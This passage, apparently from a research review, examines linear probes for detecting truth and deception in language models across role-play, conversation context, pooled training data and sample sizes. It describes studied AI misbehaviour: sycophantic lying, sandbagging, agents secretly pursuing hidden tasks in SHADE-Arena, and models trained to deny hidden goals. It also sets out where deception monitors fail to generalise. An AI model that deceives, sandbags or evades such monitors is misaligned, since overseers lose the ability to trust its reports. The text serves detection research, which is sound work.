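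The right target depends on what the probe is for. If the aim is to protect users from false information, the model's default beliefs are a sensible target, because a probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would miss a chatbot that had started promoting conspiracy theories. But a default-belief probe would also flag claims about winged horses in a story about wizards, which don't deceive the person who asked for the story.

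### Does role-play change what the model represents as true?

A probe can detect a model's default belief during role-play only if the activations still encode it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used "belief" as shorthand for a combination of truth-probe scores and behaviour, such as whether a model defends a claim when challenged and uses it in its reasoning.

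For each character, they compared false statements the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They measured changes in the probe's score on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time. But the fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended just 14% of those beliefs when challenged. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12 and the share of beliefs defended to 62%.

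Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. Scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the test.

Changing only the system prompt had a smaller effect. It lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. This was true of all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a selective shift, far too small to make the character's beliefs look true.

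Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements without a chat format, as von Klinski and colleagues did for the plain-text probe in their comparison. The plain-text probe scored only 0.607 under the shared persona, so a score that hardly changes could partly reflect a probe that works badly in conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this with chat-formatted statements. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but only at chance level at layers 24 to 30, and some of their results come from layer 30.

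Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading the claims rather than making them. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the same claims itself. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored the statements in the model's own turn, their results changed little.

A separate probe distinguished with 95% accuracy between falsehoods a character would accept and those the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The activations may therefore represent both whether a claim is true and whether the character would endorse it, although the probe may instead have learned to separate famous outdated theories from invented errors.

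These results support the idea of a default belief that survives when a prompt assigns the model a role. They also show that the idea may stop being useful if training changes what the default assistant consistently says, because a falsehood can then become the default belief. Repeating that falsehood would not be a lie by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but it would misinform users just as much.

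### Truth directions in different contexts

Even without a persona, preceding text can change how a model represents a claim. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute claims, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each claim, they subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one. They call this difference v the truth vector, and measured how far the passage turned it:

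cos θ = (v with context · v without context) / (|v with context| × |v without context|)

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, but they never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned it about 22 degrees more than random characters did. For passages that agreed, the difference was 2 degrees and not statistically significant.

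These angles are less informative about truth than the name suggests. Reversing a claim's truth label would change the sign of both vectors and leave θ the same. The angle therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, regardless of which is correct. Both truth and the instruction to support or refute may contribute to that difference.

An existing probe can also still work when the angle is large. If the probe points along the old vector, the separation it detects is proportional to the cosine of the angle. If the vector's length is unchanged, the probe keeps half of the separation at 60 degrees, and the order reverses only beyond 90 degrees. In Jayabahu's comparison of refitted and fixed probes, the refitted ones had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 versions of the prompt, while the fixed one never fell below 0.875.

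However, a fixed probe can also invert during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with no preceding text. After an "opposite day" prompt with a few reversed answers, the same probe ranked false answers above true ones.

They then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, labeled according to the facts, which is very close to von Klinski and colleagues' remedy. The new probe was robust to the opposite-day prompt, but its scores still inverted during longer role-plays, including one in which the model claimed spiritual powers and eventually described itself as a god. Scores inverted for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

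One of the conversations was about whether the model is conscious, a question with no settled answer to use as a truth label. This objection applies less to the role-play about spiritual powers. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a science fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model appeared to take part.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions after a short system prompt, and they list the lack of longer conversations as a limitation. Their probe might be more reliable in such conversations than Lampinen and colleagues' probe, because it uses the end-of-turn token rather than the "yes" or "no". Testing it on the same role-plays would show whether it is, provided the questions have clear answers and the model answered them correctly before the conversation began.

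## Training on several kinds of truth and lying at once

Von Klinski and colleagues already suspected a link between truth and compliance, so they could add questions that broke it. Training on many kinds of truth and lying together might make such guesses unnecessary. If length predicts the labels in one dataset and wording predicts them in another, neither predicts the labels in both, so the probe has to use something the datasets share.

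Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of truth, two kinds of lying and three existing deception tests (insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing).

| Kind | Labeled true or honest | Labeled false or a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
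| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a harmless act "not wrong" | Calling it "wrong" |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its original answer, which the user also prefers | The model drops its original answer for the user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement after a request for dishonesty | A true statement after the same request |

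To build the sycophancy examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without a user's opinion and took its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding the biography and opinion of a supposed expert. The two examples in each pair share a question and biography, and the model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't use agreement to predict the label. As a knowledge check, they kept only answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.5. Keeping only correct answers instead gave similar results.

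### Training on one kind and testing on another

Ying and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each kind of truth and lying, and tested it on all the others. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own kind. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four and on some of the existing deception tests, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying.

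Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score below chance is unsurprising because the labels for expectation-inverted lies mark true statements as lies. A probe that learned only to separate true from false statements using those labels would have an AUROC of 0 on the ordinary truth datasets.

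The failure on sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because the honest answer is also the one the model believes. The format could contribute, since the sycophancy replies are lettered options, while most of the other datasets consist of full factual statements. Testing the truth probes on the same multiple-choice questions without the expert's opinion would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

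### Why a pooled probe can succeed

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each one as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that the model has general truth directions that training on a single domain fails to find.

Suppose an activation has four entries. The first is 1 for every honest reply and −1 for every lie. The other three correspond to facts, flattery and sandbagging. Each of these is 3 for honest replies of its own kind and −3 for lies of that kind, but is randomly 3 or −3 for replies of the other kinds.

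A difference-of-means probe trained on facts has the direction (2, 6, 0, 0). On flattery, the facts entry is random, so honest replies score 2 + 18 = 20 or 2 − 18 = −16, and lies score 16 or −20. The probe correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of an honest reply and a lie. Training on equal numbers of facts and flattery examples gives the direction (2, 3, 3, 0). The random facts entry can then at most cancel the flattery entry, and the shared entry still puts honest replies above lies.

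| Training set | AUROC, facts | AUROC, flattery | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Facts and flattery | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

The pooled probe is perfect on the two kinds it was trained on but slightly worse than the facts probe on sandbagging, the kind left out, because both of the private entries it uses are random there. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights would avoid this by using only the shared entry. But if sandbagging lacked the shared entry, no probe trained on the other two kinds could beat chance on it.

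Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions in the real activations that each worked across the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these and others shared by some of the domains, they found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. As with the series of perpendicular CCS probes, the five general directions needn't be separate features.

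They also found that a modified cosine similarity between two probe directions predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine):

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B, trained on the test domain, is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well. The measure helps explain transfer, but it can't predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because training probe B requires labeled examples of that kind.

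The general direction did worse on Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which could make it useful for monitoring but not for changing answers.

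### What the pooled labels share

The pooled probe can't be detecting only truth, because a true statement is labeled honest after "Please tell me a fact" but labeled a lie after a request for dishonesty. Both sets of labels are consistent with compliance, since the reply labeled honest is always the one the user asked for.

Von Klinski and colleagues labeled their forced-opposite questions the other way, so a probe that tracks compliance does worse on them but better on the expectation-inverted examples. Compliance can't explain the sycophancy results, because the model agrees with the user in both examples, but a probe trained on pooled data can combine several cues. Adding another kind of lie therefore doesn't necessarily remove a confound, and the researcher's definition of a lie can introduce one.

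### Base and chat models

Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer test on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chat assistants. Probes trained on the different kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was lower, at 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The probe directions for truth and sycophancy were also less similar in the chat models.

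The question format is the same for both versions, so it can't easily explain the drop. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the result appeared only when they fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights. Even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

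### Leaving a whole kind out

A probe that succeeds on held-out examples of the kinds it was trained on may still fail on a kind that was absent from its training data. Testing this requires leaving out a whole kind, training on the rest and repeating this for each kind. Ying and colleagues report no such test across their domains. They list only the five kinds of truth and the two new kinds of lying as training data, so they may have held out the three deception tests, but elsewhere they describe the pooled probe as trained on all domains. Even if they did hold out those tests, single-kind probes already transferred to some of them, so they would be a fairly easy test of pooling.

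Other studies have mixed results. Ying and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when probes were trained on one dataset, their accuracy fell by about 25% on new tasks, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) notes that this method needs only a few examples from each dataset, though collecting so many datasets takes considerable effort. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) cites earlier detectors of invented answers that were trained on two tasks and failed on a third.

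*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a user's prompt, rather than for lying, by leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy much more than the type of probe did. Pooling datasets like these adds variety but does not match prompts across the two classes. Only seven of the datasets contained both classes, so a probe could often fit the training labels by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

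The training set in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. It is balanced between honest and false final replies and controlled for length. In most families, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a truthful or false "Yes" or "No", so the label can't be inferred from the first answer or the final word alone.

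In SHADE-Arena, an agent sometimes pursues a hidden task that its user didn't request. The best probe tested on it had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. Steps taken before the agent started on the hidden task counted as honest, so a probe could not get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction to pursue that task. On Kimi K3, the largest model in the study, an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and two probes that were more complex scored 0.98.

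All the probes also scored at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods, except on the smallest model. This test was easier than monitoring ordinary replies because it used only answers that a judge had rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Questioning the models and using their probabilities of admitting or denying the lie worked about as well, at 0.913.

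This is good evidence that pooled probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of falsehood, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. When Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of training data, they took equal shares from all 28 families each time. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full set, so more examples helped when the mix stayed the same.

### Restricting the directions a probe can use

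If a probe fails because it gives weight to private entries, a researcher could remove those entries instead of adding sentences. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars tried this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing deception and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading tests, Report and Confirm.

They found the 100 axes along which the role-playing activations varied most. Then they added axes to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labeled examples from the target test. They selected 8 to 15 axes on average. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing but used target labels to choose the axes, so the result is an upper bound on what such a selection could achieve.

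To choose axes without target labels, they showed a language model the role-playing examples at the two ends of each axis. The model described the contrast and rated how well that contrast should carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 axes that received the highest rating in each of two runs.

| Target test | All directions | Axes chosen by the language model | Axes chosen with target labels |
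|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap on Report but only 25% on sandbagging. The Confirm test is uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. Keeping the axes that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, as one would expect if that probe relied on cues specific to role-playing.

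The method reduces the need for new training sentences, but someone still has to judge which contrasts reflect deception. It also can't add a direction that the role-playing examples don't contain. The experiment used one model and one source dataset, so the size of the improvement may differ with other models or datasets.

### How many examples are needed

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probe accuracy depends on the number of training labels. Their truth dataset contains up to a million statements in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They trained probes with 32 to a million labels on each of 20 base models and calculated the error as 1 − AUROC.

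For a probe that uses every layer and token of the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted

floor(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

E = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. For the model with 72 billion parameters, the formula gives AUROCs of about 0.59 with 100 labels, 0.82 with 1,000, 0.92 with 10,000 and 0.94 with a million. Individual measurements can differ from the fit by as much as 0.115. A simpler linear probe on the last token approached its limit with fewer labels.

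Additional labels eventually stop helping, and the remaining error depends on the model. Smaller models may have more remaining error partly because they don't know some of these facts. The formula describes error only on new examples of the same kind, so it can't be used to estimate how many labels would remove a confound. DolusChat, the largest training set in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had the lowest compliance score on Llama, while a much smaller matched set passed that test.

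Confirmed lies may be much scarcer than honest replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra honest replies help when only a few lies are available. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's responses to MASK questions, keeping only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure. With 1 to 10 lies, using 340 honest replies instead of one per lie raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average. A similar test on spam email gave a gain of 0.045. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains fell to 0.007 for lies and zero for spam. These averages cover their five best probe designs, some of which were non-linear.

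The difference of means helps explain the gain. If both groups have the same spread, the noise in the direction is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of lies and honest replies. With five of each, this is 0.40. Raising the number of honest replies to 340 reduces it to about 0.20, but adding more can't reduce it below 0.20 because the five lies alone contribute that much.

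Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding 10 or 20 times as many reduced accuracy, apparently because the probes began to learn the generator's style. When a training set has only a few lies, any topic or phrase they share becomes a confound, and synthetic lies modeled on them are likely to repeat it.

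Probes may need fewer examples to handle different writing styles than to handle different kinds of lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on four writing styles was enough for deception probes to work on styles absent from the training data. It also recommends using several probes rather than a single direction.

### One general probe or several targeted ones

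Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them most and train a probe for each. Concealment, lying under pressure and inventing evidence may differ too much for one probe to detect them all. Targeted instruction pairs did better in their ten tests, but the researchers had chosen those pairs using the test results.

They ran two checks to address that bias. The targeted probe that scored best on half of a test set was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated scenarios for 16 named types of deception, so that they knew the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the default probe on 12 types and ranked in the top three on eight.

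The second check favours targeted probes in one respect. Natarajan and colleagues produced the deceptive replies by instructing the model to use the type of deception being tested, so a probe could succeed by detecting an instruction similar to those used in training, even though the wording differed. They acknowledge that many probes did well on several of the same types, including evasion and forgery, and that the probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were closely correlated, so the 16 named types may not correspond to 16 separate signals in the model. These comparisons used only Gemma-2-9B.

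A developer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect would have to run several probes at once, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest, and each probe adds false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, together they flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Correlated probes would flag fewer honest replies, but each would also catch less of the deception that the others miss.

Natarajan and colleagues trained every probe, including their general one, on a single pair of instructions rather than on pooled data. Ying and colleagues did train a pooled probe, and it roughly matched the best single-domain probe in each domain. This suggests that a general probe need not be much worse than a targeted one on kinds of deception it has seen. A fairer comparison would train one probe on all 16 types and the targeted probes on the same examples, then test them on a type that none had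 seen.
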